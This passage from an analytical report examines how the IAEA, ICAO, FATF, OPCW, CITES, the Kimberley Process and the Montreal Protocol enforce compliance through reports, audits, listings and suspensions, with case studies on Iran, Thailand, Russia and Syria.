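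Snapback therefore prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but a veto can still block almost everything needed to make them work. Governments that want to enforce the sanctions have a legal basis to do so. Those that want to trade with Iran can cite the Russian and Chinese position, and no panel documents the trade.

### The second report

The war that began in February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and damaged more nuclear facilities. In June, during a fragile ceasefire, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, but Iran supplied no information. The agency reported that it was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, this inability to verify is the alternative ground for a report. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

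Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In November he said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, part of Iran's state broadcaster. This argument has some merit, because a government cannot fairly be held responsible for damage that others caused. But the agency says that no technical reason now keeps its inspectors out. The argument also does not answer the June 2025 finding, which concerned Iran's conduct before any of the strikes, as Murphy (2026) points out in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

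The report imposed no new sanctions. The Council met to discuss it on 27 October, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran to grant access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the Board's move as largely symbolic. Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). The General Assembly had already debated the September veto, but it cannot overturn vetoes.

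The Board's 15-month delay probably made little difference to this outcome. Russia and China had voted against the finding in June 2025, so the Council would almost certainly have been as divided if the report had arrived then. The delay may have been worth trying, since the Cairo agreement came during it. But when the Board acted, the UN sanctions had already returned by another route, so reporting Iran carried little further threat.

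At the Board's next meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Inspectors had visited only one plant in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the bombing. Murphy reported in September that the agency believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site.

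Unlike North Korea, Iran has not withdrawn from the treaty. It told the agency in November that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards when conditions allowed, but that it would not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening further attacks. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The agency has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return in stages.

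## How do ICAO safety audits lead to penalties?

ICAO sends its most serious audit findings about a state to all its members and leaves it to them to restrict that state's airlines. Each government can act alone because it controls which foreign airlines land at its airports. The FATF similarly leaves it to banks to impose the consequences of its listings. The IAEA instead reports a state to the Security Council, where a single veto can stop any penalty.

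### What the auditors examine

ICAO audits governments, not companies. Auditors may visit an airline or an airport, but national officials go with them, and any problem they notice there counts only as a finding against the state, according to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011). If an airline keeps poor maintenance records, the auditors want to know why the state's inspectors did not notice, or what they did about it.

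The audits test eight "critical elements" of a state's supervision. The table shows the number of questions on each element in the 2020 edition of the questionnaire, from ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), and the average scores of 159 states, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | Questions | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
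|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 30 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 109 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Authorities with staff, money and clear duties | 72 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 51 | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 130 | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 233 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance | 113 | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 52 | 55.1 | 57.1 |

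The first five elements cover what a state has set up, and the last three cover how the state uses it. Over the decade, scores on the first five rose by almost 10 points on average, while scores on the last three rose by less than 4. As with the FATF's standards, governments have found it easier to pass laws and create offices than to make them work.

A state's overall score, its "effective implementation", is the share of the questions that apply to it which it answers satisfactorily:

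$$\text{EI} = \frac{\text{satisfactory questions}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100$$

A country that satisfies the auditors on 508 of 750 applicable questions scores 67.7 per cent. ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly, the meeting of all its members, that the world average was 67.71 per cent at the end of 2024. Of the 187 states audited by then, 133 scored 60 per cent or more.

Every question counts the same, so the score can hide a dangerous weakness. A country that failed all 52 questions on resolving safety problems and passed everything else would score 93 per cent. ICAO partly corrects for this with a second score based on 212 priority questions, which relate most directly to operational safety.

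Scores can also be very old. ICAO carried out 36 full audits in the three years to 2024, and at that rate it would need 16 years to visit every member. It gives priority to states where the risk looks greatest, so some others wait much longer. ICAO's (2026) table of airport oversight scores still listed North Korea at 84 per cent, from a 2008 audit, and New Zealand at 73 per cent, from one in July 2025. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the audit programme in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results, according to the programme's newsletter, ICAO's *Insight* (2026).

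### From a finding to a public warning

ICAO publishes its audit schedule each June for the following year. A full audit usually takes a little under two weeks on site. If the state has no evidence to show the auditors, they normally record a failure. They brief officials every day, so the closing meeting should not surprise anyone. The state can comment on the draft report, and it must propose a corrective action plan for each finding, which ICAO reviews and then monitors online.

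Most findings never lead to a penalty. In 2025 ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. One full audit can open a couple of hundred findings and a state may need years to close them, so the gap does not mean that supervision is getting worse. A study group ICAO set up in 2026 will consider, among other things, whether to change the timelines for corrective action plans.

Between audits, ICAO can send a state a mandatory information request. Each state signs an agreement with ICAO that obliges it to answer, and a late or incomplete answer can itself produce a finding. ICAO sent four of these requests from 2022 to 2024 and closed all four satisfactorily.

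ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might issue an operating certificate without proper checks and then let the airline keep flying abroad on it.

ICAO gives a state time to fix problems at each stage. The audit team's leader tells the government about a suspected safety concern as soon as the team finds it, so that the government can start fixing it. A committee at headquarters then reviews the evidence, and the state has about 15 days to reply. If the committee confirms the concern, ICAO posts it on a restricted website that all its members can see. If the state has not resolved it after 90 days, ICAO tells the public.

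ICAO's separate audits of aviation security, which cover matters such as passenger screening, suggest that this early warning works. From 2022 to 2024 ICAO identified ten significant security concerns, but states dealt with another 17 before ICAO posted them on the members' website. ICAO does not make security concerns public, so these governments were not trying to avoid bad publicity.

The public notice of a safety concern is mildly worded. It says that the state is not supervising its airlines and airports well enough, which does not necessarily mean that any particular one is unsafe. The most important clause comes near the end, where ICAO adds that it has given the technical details to all its members for "any actions that they may consider necessary to ensure safety".

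This openness developed slowly. In the voluntary scheme that ICAO ran from 1996, full reports went only to the state concerned. When audits became compulsory in 1999, other governments received summaries. They gained access to full results in 2005 and to a new category, significant safety concerns, in 2006. The public could not see unresolved concerns until 2014. So when governments accepted compulsory audits, a bad result would embarrass them only in front of other governments.

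To have a concern lifted, a state sends evidence that it has solved the problem. ICAO then normally sends a validation mission, which is shorter than an audit and checks only the corrections. Headquarters reviews what the mission collected before ICAO removes the concern.

### How many concerns are open

According to ICAO, three concerns affecting seven states were open at the end of 2021. One concern can cover several countries if they share a regulator, as some small eastern Caribbean states do. From 2022 to 2024 ICAO identified eleven more concerns, and states resolved five. That left nine, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight of the nine dated from those three years, so states had resolved only three of the eleven new concerns by the end of 2024. The ninth had been open since 2018.

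ICAO identified only three new concerns in the three years to 2021. The pandemic probably explains much of the rise to eleven, because it interrupted audits and left more to find when they resumed. The situation has changed since 2024. ICAO sent a four-day validation mission to Bhutan in May 2026. When a state has an open concern, ICAO sends such a mission only after the state has supplied enough evidence of a solution.

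Fifty-four audited states scored below 60 per cent, but only six have an open concern. A low score means that a state's system is weak in general, while ICAO raises a concern only when an auditor finds a specific and immediate risk. A state with something to hide therefore has a reason to put off the audit.

From 2022 to 2024, states asked ICAO to postpone ten safety audits or other activities, and in 2025 they asked it to postpone seven. Bahrain postponed an audit due in December 2025 and then the replacement planned for the following summer. The Philippines postponed one from March 2025 to September 2026, and meanwhile its score for overseeing airports was still based on a 2017 visit.

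ICAO has responded with graduated steps. It asks for at least 120 days' notice of a postponement and, except in exceptional circumstances, invites states that give less to repay the costs it cannot recover. It also gives the reasons for each postponement in a plan that members can read. Under the latest edition of its manual, a state that keeps putting off an audit can receive a mandatory information request, which can lead to a significant safety concern. Refusing to let the auditors in can therefore bring the same penalty as failing the audit.

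### Why other states can refuse a plane

The legal basis for penalties is Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses or approves its crew. Other members must recognise these certificates and licences, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO's rules on aircraft operations apply the same condition to airlines' operating certificates. Many bilateral agreements on air routes also let one government suspend the other's airlines over safety.

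Article 33 does not specify who decides whether a country has met the standards, so each government can judge for itself without waiting for a court or committee to rule. A significant safety concern gives it a good reason to do so. Most countries lack the staff to investigate other countries' regulators, but the United States and the European Union do so systematically, and other governments often follow their judgments.

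The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators since 1992, a program it began after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990. FAA officials assess whether a country's regulator meets ICAO standards for licensing crews, operating aircraft and keeping them airworthy. Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but no airline from that country can start new ones. US airlines also have to stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

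The European Union's Air Safety List bans airlines outright. The EU created it in response to the January 2004 crash of an Egyptian charter plane off Sharm el-Sheikh, which killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline from its airspace, but the passengers did not know. Under a 2005 regulation, the European Commission publishes one list for the whole Union, advised by experts from member governments. The Commission can ban a single airline, or every airline a country certifies if it does not trust that country's regulator. Well over a hundred airlines are on the list, most of them because of country-wide bans.

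Category 2 mainly hurts airlines that want to grow on American routes. The European list also affects travellers who never fly to Europe, because travel companies in the EU must tell customers which airline will carry them and, in many cases, offer a refund if it is on the list.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand is the best-known case of a country that went through all these steps. ICAO audited it in January 2015, after years in which low-cost airlines had grown much faster than their regulator, the Department of Civil Aviation. The department had roughly a dozen inspectors for several dozen airlines. According to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*, the country met only 21 of the 100 criteria inspected, with problems in areas such as personnel licensing. The significant safety concern was about how the department certified airlines.

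Japan acted first, in late March 2015, when only governments could see ICAO's safety concern about Thailand. It stopped Thai airlines from adding charter flights or changing their schedules but let their existing flights continue. South Korea and China imposed similar limits. ICAO made the concern public on 18 June. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 on 1 December, but later that month the European Commission decided not to ban any Thai airline.

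The restrictions came during a tourist boom, which gave the government a strong reason to act quickly. In October 2015 it replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, and put a separate body in charge of running state airports. The new authority hired foreign experts, including a team from the British regulator's consultancy arm, and re-examined every airline that flew abroad. On 1 September 2017 it stopped international flights by airlines that had not yet passed. An ICAO mission visited later that month, and ICAO lifted the concern on 6 October, almost 28 months after publishing it.

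Thailand's improvements went beyond paperwork. In a new full audit in August and September 2025, ICAO gave the country 85 per cent for airport oversight, about 20 points above the world average. Thailand also suspended its own airlines, a convincing sign that the new regulator would use its powers. Most countries score worst in this area.

The effect on traffic is harder to judge. Foreign visitors to Thailand rose from about 30 million in 2015 to more than 35 million in 2017, so the warning did not keep tourists away. Thai airlines lost the chance to grow on some of their best routes, and foreign competitors could carry the extra passengers. The penalty fell mainly on the airlines, including well-run ones, even though the state had caused the problem.

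The FAA did not return Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had lifted its concern. A country can satisfy ICAO and still remain under a national penalty, because the FAA does its own assessments and has no duty to follow ICAO's. The delay did limited damage, because Thai Airways had ended its last US route a few weeks before the downgrade.

### Do the lists favour the countries that write them?

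Mexico's case shows why some people suspect commercial motives behind downgrades. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. In between, as travel recovered from the pandemic, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, their largest foreign market, while American airlines could still expand on those routes and gained passengers. This can happen without any bias at the FAA, because a downgrade restricts only the foreign airlines and so helps their competitors from the country that issues it.

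The FAA does not seem to spare countries friendly to the United States from downgrades. It put Israel in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012 and India from 2014 to 2015, and it has also downgraded Mexico and Thailand. Political interest may still influence when the FAA announces a decision or how hard officials press a government beforehand, but outsiders can seldom see that stage.

The African Airlines Association has long complained that the European list damages African airlines, even those that never fly to Europe, and that ICAO should be the judge instead. In 2024, ICAO's scores for western and central Africa averaged 83 per cent for aviation law, close to the 85 per cent in its Europe and North Atlantic region, but only 36 per cent for resolving safety problems, against 70 per cent. Europe therefore has grounds for concern about supervision in many of the countries it lists. But the same scores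 suggest that governments there lack inspectors and money, which a ban does not provide, rather than the will to comply.

ICAO also audits the countries that judge others. It audited the United States in 2024 and France in 2025, whereas the FAA does not rate itself and the EU handles its own airlines under separate rules. ICAO's findings are therefore harder to dismiss as self-interested, but they arrive more slowly.

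### Do audits make flying safer?

ICAO's own analysts projected the number of fatal accidents after 1999 by applying the lowest annual rate from 1975 to 1999 to the growth in traffic since then. The actual number fell, whereas the projection rose.

The comparison is weak evidence of the audits' effect because it assumes that without them the accident rate would have stopped improving in 1999. The rate had already been falling for decades as aircraft, navigation and training got better, and ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed. A better test would compare accidents and traffic in countries that had a downgrade or a public concern with those in countries that had equally low scores but neither penalty, over the several years that followed.

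Changes in the scores are closer to what the audits could plausibly influence. Over ten years, states' scores rose in 50 audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO sees this as a sign that the programme works. But in the most recent figures, from 2022 to 2024, scores rose in 25 audits, by an average of 11 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 17, so there was almost no change overall.

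The world average score has still risen, partly because states also gain points through validation missions. These mainly cover problems that a state says it has solved, so they tend to raise the score. A full audit covers everything again and can show that a country has slipped back, as happens with countries that return to the FATF's grey list.

The average can also move when no country has changed at all. The 2020 edition of the questions lowered it by about 1.5 points.

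### Powers that ICAO rarely uses

The Chicago Convention gives ICAO stronger powers than publishing a notice. Article 54(j) requires the Council, the 36 governments that run ICAO between Assemblies, to report any breach of the Convention to the other members. Under Article 84, the Council also decides disputes over the Convention's meaning or application that members cannot settle by negotiation. A government that is party to a dispute cannot vote on it, and either side can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice.

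The penalties come after a final decision. If the Council rules that an airline is not obeying that decision, Article 87 obliges every member to close its airspace to the airline. This would be far harsher than a Category 2 rating because no member could opt out. Under Article 88, the Assembly "shall suspend" the voting power of a member state that is in default under the Convention's rules on disputes.

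ICAO has never applied either penalty. A government must first bring a case against another, win it in a Council made up of other governments, and then win any appeal. Poor supervision rarely gives a country reason to bring a case, since it can simply refuse the other country's planes. A decision also needs a majority of all Council members, not just of those voting, so abstentions help the accused state, whereas the IAEA does not count abstentions.

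For most of its history, the Council pushed the parties to such disputes towards a settlement. It first ruled on who was right in May 2025, in a case that Australia and the Netherlands had brought in 2022. It found that Russia had broken the Convention when a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Russia denies responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

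### Russia keeps the planes

Russia's dispute with ICAO over aircraft safety began with its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to take back several hundred aircraft rented to Russian airlines. Most were registered in Bermuda and Ireland, which were therefore responsible for their safety. Both suspended the aircraft's certificates because they could no longer be sure the planes were fit to fly.

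Russia passed a law in March that let its airlines put the planes on the Russian register without the owners' consent. Article 18 of the Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. This ensures that one government is responsible for each aircraft. When two countries claim a plane, its owner and foreign inspectors cannot tell whose maintenance records to trust.

Penalties followed quickly in April 2022, when the FAA put Russia in Category 2 and the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list. ICAO issued a significant safety concern in June. The Council also reported Russia's breaches to the other members and took the matter to the Assembly, which called on Russia that autumn to end the breaches.

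These steps put much less pressure on Russia than similar ones had put on Thailand. The EU, the United States, Britain and Canada had already closed their airspace to Russian planes because of the war, so a poor safety rating closed few further routes. Thailand had too few inspectors and could hire more, but Russia had broken the rule on purpose to keep its airlines flying, and it would have lost much of its modern fleet if it had returned the aircraft.

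Some pressure came from countries that had not joined the sanctions. In 2022 Russian media reported that China was refusing to admit the re-registered planes. Russian airlines could use those planes on domestic flights, which do not need foreign recognition, and use others abroad. From 2023 Russia also began paying some of the leasing companies for their aircraft. This settled who owned those planes and removed the reason for their double registration, in effect ending part of the breach.

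Russia also lost its place on the ICAO Council, which members elect every three years. On 1 October 2022 it fell six votes short of the majority it needed to keep its seat among the states of chief importance in air transport, and it failed to win a seat again in September 2025. Losing these elections was not a formal penalty, and the Convention did not require proof of a breach. Governments voted in secret and could have had many reasons. Russia remains a member, with a vote in the Assembly and the same duty to accept audits, and the safety concern about it was still open at the end of 2024.

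## What does suspending a state achieve?

Suspension can take away a state's voice, meaning its votes, committee seats or place at meetings, or a benefit such as trade or financial help. Losing a voice mainly troubles a government's diplomats, while losing a benefit hurts exporters and others at home, who may then press the government to comply. In civil aviation, governments regularly suspend a benefit by refusing to accept another state's safety certificates, but ICAO has never used Article 88 of its convention, which would take away a member's vote.

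### Russia loses its voice in the FATF

The FATF reduced Russia's role in stages after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That June, the FATF barred Russia from leadership posts, from supplying experts for other countries' evaluations, and from decisions on standards, governance and membership, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*. It added further restrictions in October and suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. It had never suspended a member before, the compliance news service GRIP noted.

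Russia must still apply the FATF's standards and pay its dues. It also keeps its rights in the Eurasian Group, the FATF's regional partner body, and held that group's presidency in 2024, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

The FATF said it suspended Russia because the war ran counter to its core principles. To list Russia, it would instead have to make a case against the country's financial controls. Russia's last mutual evaluation, in 2019, found a good understanding of the risks and a solid legal framework, but weaknesses in supervising banks and prosecuting complex cases. Ukraine argues that Russia should be listed because of its dealings with North Korea and Iran, which are both on the black list.

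The FATF's consensus rule is another obstacle to blacklisting Russia. China, India, Brazil and South Africa are members and have kept trading with Russia, so they have reason to oppose a listing. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that defence and energy cooperation would suffer if the FATF listed it.

In October 2024 the FATF discussed a Ukrainian proposal to blacklist Russia but did not adopt it (O'Donoghue, *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*). It again advised countries to watch for attempts to evade the sanctions on Russia (Ukrinform, *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*). Jacques Sapir, a French economist, told Russia's state news agency that blacklisting Russia would discredit the FATF and break it apart (TASS, *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists*). TASS has an obvious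 interest in that view, but a split is a reasonable fear when large members disagree so sharply. In February 2026 the FATF confirmed that Russia's suspension "continues to stand" (FATF, 2026).

Russia continued the war after its suspension. Its financial regulator said, correctly, that the suspension itself placed no restrictions on banks in Russia or abroad. Russia still engages with the FATF, however. In November 2026 Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of its central bank, told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing for a FATF review in 2028, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). Poor results in that review could lead to a listing, which would harm Russia far more than the loss of its vote.

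The European Union put Russia on its own list of high-risk countries without waiting for the FATF. European banks have since been blocking accounts and checking customers with Russian passports more often, according to *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), which the Ukrainian site Daily News published as partner content. Banks already had reason to avoid Russian customers because of the sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the EU's listing added.

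### Syria loses its vote on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared its weapons for destruction. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

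The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The OPCW had never done this to a member, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and still had to admit inspectors and destroy its weapons.

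Bashar al-Assad's government conceded nothing to regain its vote. From 2021 it refused a visa to the lead expert of the OPCW team checking its chemical weapons declaration, which kept the team out for more than two years. The government may have hardened its attitude because of the suspension, but it had already obstructed inspectors for years. Chemical attacks apparently continued. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* reports that, according to Syria's new envoy, the last documented one took place on 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell.

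Syria's new government opened the sites to OPCW teams, which during 2025 took samples, interviewed former experts and obtained documents they had been unable to get for more than a decade. In June 2026 Syria added undeclared facilities, munitions and stores to its declaration. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only when the OPCW's head confirmed that it had completed all the measures required in 2020. Of 26 issues, 19 were still open.

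Members had already relaxed that condition. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. Holding the new government to the original condition would have punished it for secrets its predecessor had kept. But other suspended states may still ask for the same treatment, despite the declaration about precedent.

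L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the 2021 suspension largely symbolic, and the suspension did not change Assad's conduct. It was more useful after his fall, because it gave the new authorities something to win back. Syria's envoy pressed to have its voting rights restored without waiting for the next annual meeting.

### Stopping trade in wildlife

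CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, requires permits for trade in about 40,000 kinds of animals and plants. Between its full conferences, a Standing Committee of member governments handles breaches. It can ask a state for special reports or an action plan. As a last resort, it can recommend that all members stop trading with the state, in particular species or in everything CITES covers, until the state complies.

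John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, counted more than 30 recommendations to suspend trade in force in January 2024. Some were for failing to send annual trade reports, and others for failing to pass wildlife laws or to control heavy trade in a species. The CITES Standing Committee has recommended a halt to all CITES trade with Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Venezuela because they made too little progress on legislation (tralac's *CITES meeting takes bold decisions in fight against illicit wildlife trafficking*).

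States often get a last chance to avoid suspension. In October 2018 the committee recommended suspending commercial trade with Comoros and Ecuador, but gave them 60 days to act or to submit an acceptable timetable for new laws, according to CITES records. The convention does not oblige members to follow such a recommendation, although Scanlon says they are expected to.

Several governments have responded quickly to suspension. Thailand came under a trade suspension in April 1991 and passed a new wildlife law, and the suspension ended a year later. Italy tightened its enforcement within eight months of a suspension in June 1992. In March 2023 CITES told members to stop commercial trade with Mexico because its plan to protect the vaquita, a small porpoise that drowns in illegal fishing nets, was inadequate. Mexico submitted a better plan, and CITES lifted the suspension in less than three weeks.

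Mexico had reason to respond quickly because the suspension also affected exporters of crocodile leather, plant wax and other goods unrelated to the vaquita, the porpoise at issue. But CITES lifted the suspension in return for an improved plan, before anyone could know whether Mexico would carry it out. Only about ten vaquitas were left, so if the plan failed there would be little time for another penalty.

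Scanlon thinks the system has not produced universal compliance but has advanced the convention "much faster than would otherwise have been the case". He ran the system himself, and he does not compare suspended countries with similar ones that were not suspended. He also criticises the committee for moving to trade sanctions too quickly and inconsistently, and warns that states may stop inviting CITES officials to visit. In 2025 the committee considered asking for a study of past suspensions, including their legal basis (CITES's *Draft Decisions on Scope and Application of a Recommendation to Suspend Trade* (2025)).

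### Diamonds from the Central African Republic

The Kimberley Process began in 2003 as an agreement to stop rebels from paying for wars with rough diamonds. Participating governments certify each shipment and trade rough diamonds only with one another. If they suspend a country, they stop accepting its certificates, and its legal exports of rough diamonds stop.

In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka seized power in the Central African Republic, and in May the Kimberley Process suspended the country. In 2012 the country had exported about 370,000 carats of diamonds, worth roughly 60 million dollars. UN investigators estimated that smugglers took out 140,000 carats in about the first year and a half of the ban. That is about a quarter of the roughly 550,000 carats the country would have exported in that time at the 2012 rate. The ban does not account for the whole difference, because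 the war disrupted mining and dealers in the capital kept buying and storing diamonds.

The suspension badly hurt the estimated 80,000 to 100,000 people who dig for diamonds by hand. They had not carried out the coup, but they now had to sell to smugglers or to dealers who could not legally export.

In 2015 the Kimberley Process narrowed the ban, agreeing to let the country export diamonds from government-controlled districts where no rebels were active. Shipments resumed the following year. This allowed some miners back into the legal market without opening it to the rebels, but the arrangement required people on the ground who could tell which district a stone came from. Smuggling continued, partly because a diamond from a banned area is easy to carry into an approved one.

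The Kimberley Process lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024, after more than eleven years, although parts of the country were still not at peace. The government had come to depend on fighters from Russia's Wagner group. In 2023 the United States sanctioned a local diamond-buying company that it said Wagner's leader controlled. The Kimberley Process could not treat that company's stones as "conflict diamonds", because its definition covers only diamonds that fund rebels fighting a government.

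### Help first under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state can report its own difficulties in complying, and a committee of ten members reviews the case. The members' 1992 list of responses begins with assistance, such as money, training and help with collecting data, because many of the states that fall behind lack the means to comply. Formal cautions come next, and the suspension of rights, including those related to trade and funding, comes last.

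A state that has fallen behind normally agrees to a plan with yearly targets. As long as it meets them, the other members treat it as in good standing and it keeps its funding. If it misses them, the other members can warn it that suppliers may stop selling it the chemicals concerned. Rich members have paid more than 4 billion dollars into a fund that helps developing countries replace ozone-destroying chemicals, so losing access to that money would also be a penalty.

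Russia's case shows how members can combine help with trade limits. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the 1996 deadline. The other members tied international funding to its progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals to other former Soviet states. Russia protested but ended CFC production in 2000, after foreign donors agreed to help pay for closing the factories. Without the money, this would probably have taken longer. The export limits kept Russia's surplus from undercutting companies elsewhere that had stopped production.

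The protocol's members have ended almost all production of the original chemicals, but the procedure explains only part of this success. Industry found affordable substitutes, and, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, much of the early reduction would have happened anyway.

### How often do suspended states return?

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have collected the most complete record of how states leave international organisations. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 exits across 534 organisations since 1914. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and about 100 were suspensions, or roughly one suspension a year.

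*The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) finds that about a third of organisations' charters allow suspension, and that most suspensions follow political backsliding such as a coup. Grundsfeld, who counts any temporary loss of procedural rights, finds 96 suspensions by regional organisations alone between 1990 and 2022. The main causes he identifies are unconstitutional changes of government, massive human rights violations and attacks on other countries, not technical failures of the kind that the FATF and ICAO look for.

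Members do not suspend every state that qualifies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *Credible Commitments?* (2019) that members tend to protect geopolitically important states, especially those with a lot of oil. This matches the FATF members' reluctance to list Russia.

About 80 per cent of suspended states eventually return, compared with about half of those that withdraw (United Nations University's *Exit from International Organizations*). The figure counts readmissions, whether or not the state reformed. The African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013 after the army removed its elected president, and readmitted it a year later, after the general who led the takeover won a presidential election. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 over its violence against protesters and readmitted it in 2023 with Assad still in office. The rate of compliance must therefore be lower than 80 per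 cent, and some of the states that did comply had first changed their government.

Suspension may still harm a state's reputation with investors. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, summarizing their *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), say that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after an exit, a term that covers both suspension and withdrawal. Some of these downgrades may be due to the event that led to the suspension, because a coup frightens investors whether or not anyone suspends the country.

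### Does suspension drive states out?

Critics of suspension argue that it cuts an organisation off from the government it most needs to influence, and that it may push the government into leaving. Greece's military rulers left the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, in December 1969, just before its members could vote to suspend them. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after a warning that it might be suspended. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, in January 2025, after it suspended all three over military coups. ECOWAS had also imposed economic sanctions on Mali and Niger and threatened to use force in Niger, so suspension was not their only grievance.

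A state's exit can also hurt people who depend on the organisation's protection. Steininger (2021) finds that human rights bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa have been reluctant to suspend members because of the effect on the population and civil society. The Council of Europe suspended Russia after it invaded Ukraine, then expelled it in March 2022, a day after Russia announced it was leaving. Once Russia's obligations ended that September, Russians could no longer bring complaints about new abuses to the European Court of Human Rights, and more than 17,000 existing complaints against Russia were still undecided.

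Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states leave organisations with tough enforcement no more often than they leave other organisations, and that governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to withdraw. Organisations seldom use their toughest penalties, however, so these averages do not rule out a risk that states will leave in the hardest cases. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a warning of that risk for any body that inspects weapons.

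Supporters of suspension reply that letting a member break the rules and keep all its rights weakens the rules for everyone. The Council of Europe's earlier dealings with Russia are relevant to both arguments. Its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's votes in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. The delegation then stayed away, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contribution. In 2019 the assembly restored the votes although Russia still held Crimea. Russian citizens gained three more years of access to the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia had learned that it could outlast the penalty by withholding money.

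It is hard to measure how much an unpunished breach weakens a rule, because other members rarely say that it influenced them. The case for suspension is strongest when the offender helps to run the system. If the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had not suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a government that investigators had linked to sarin attacks would have kept its vote on the inspectors' budget.

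Organisations can reduce the conflict between these aims by taking away only a state's say in decisions. When the FATF suspended Russia and the OPCW suspended Syria, both states kept their duties and remained subject to outside checks, and neither left. Assad's government did keep inspectors out, but if Syria had left, it would have had no duty to admit them.

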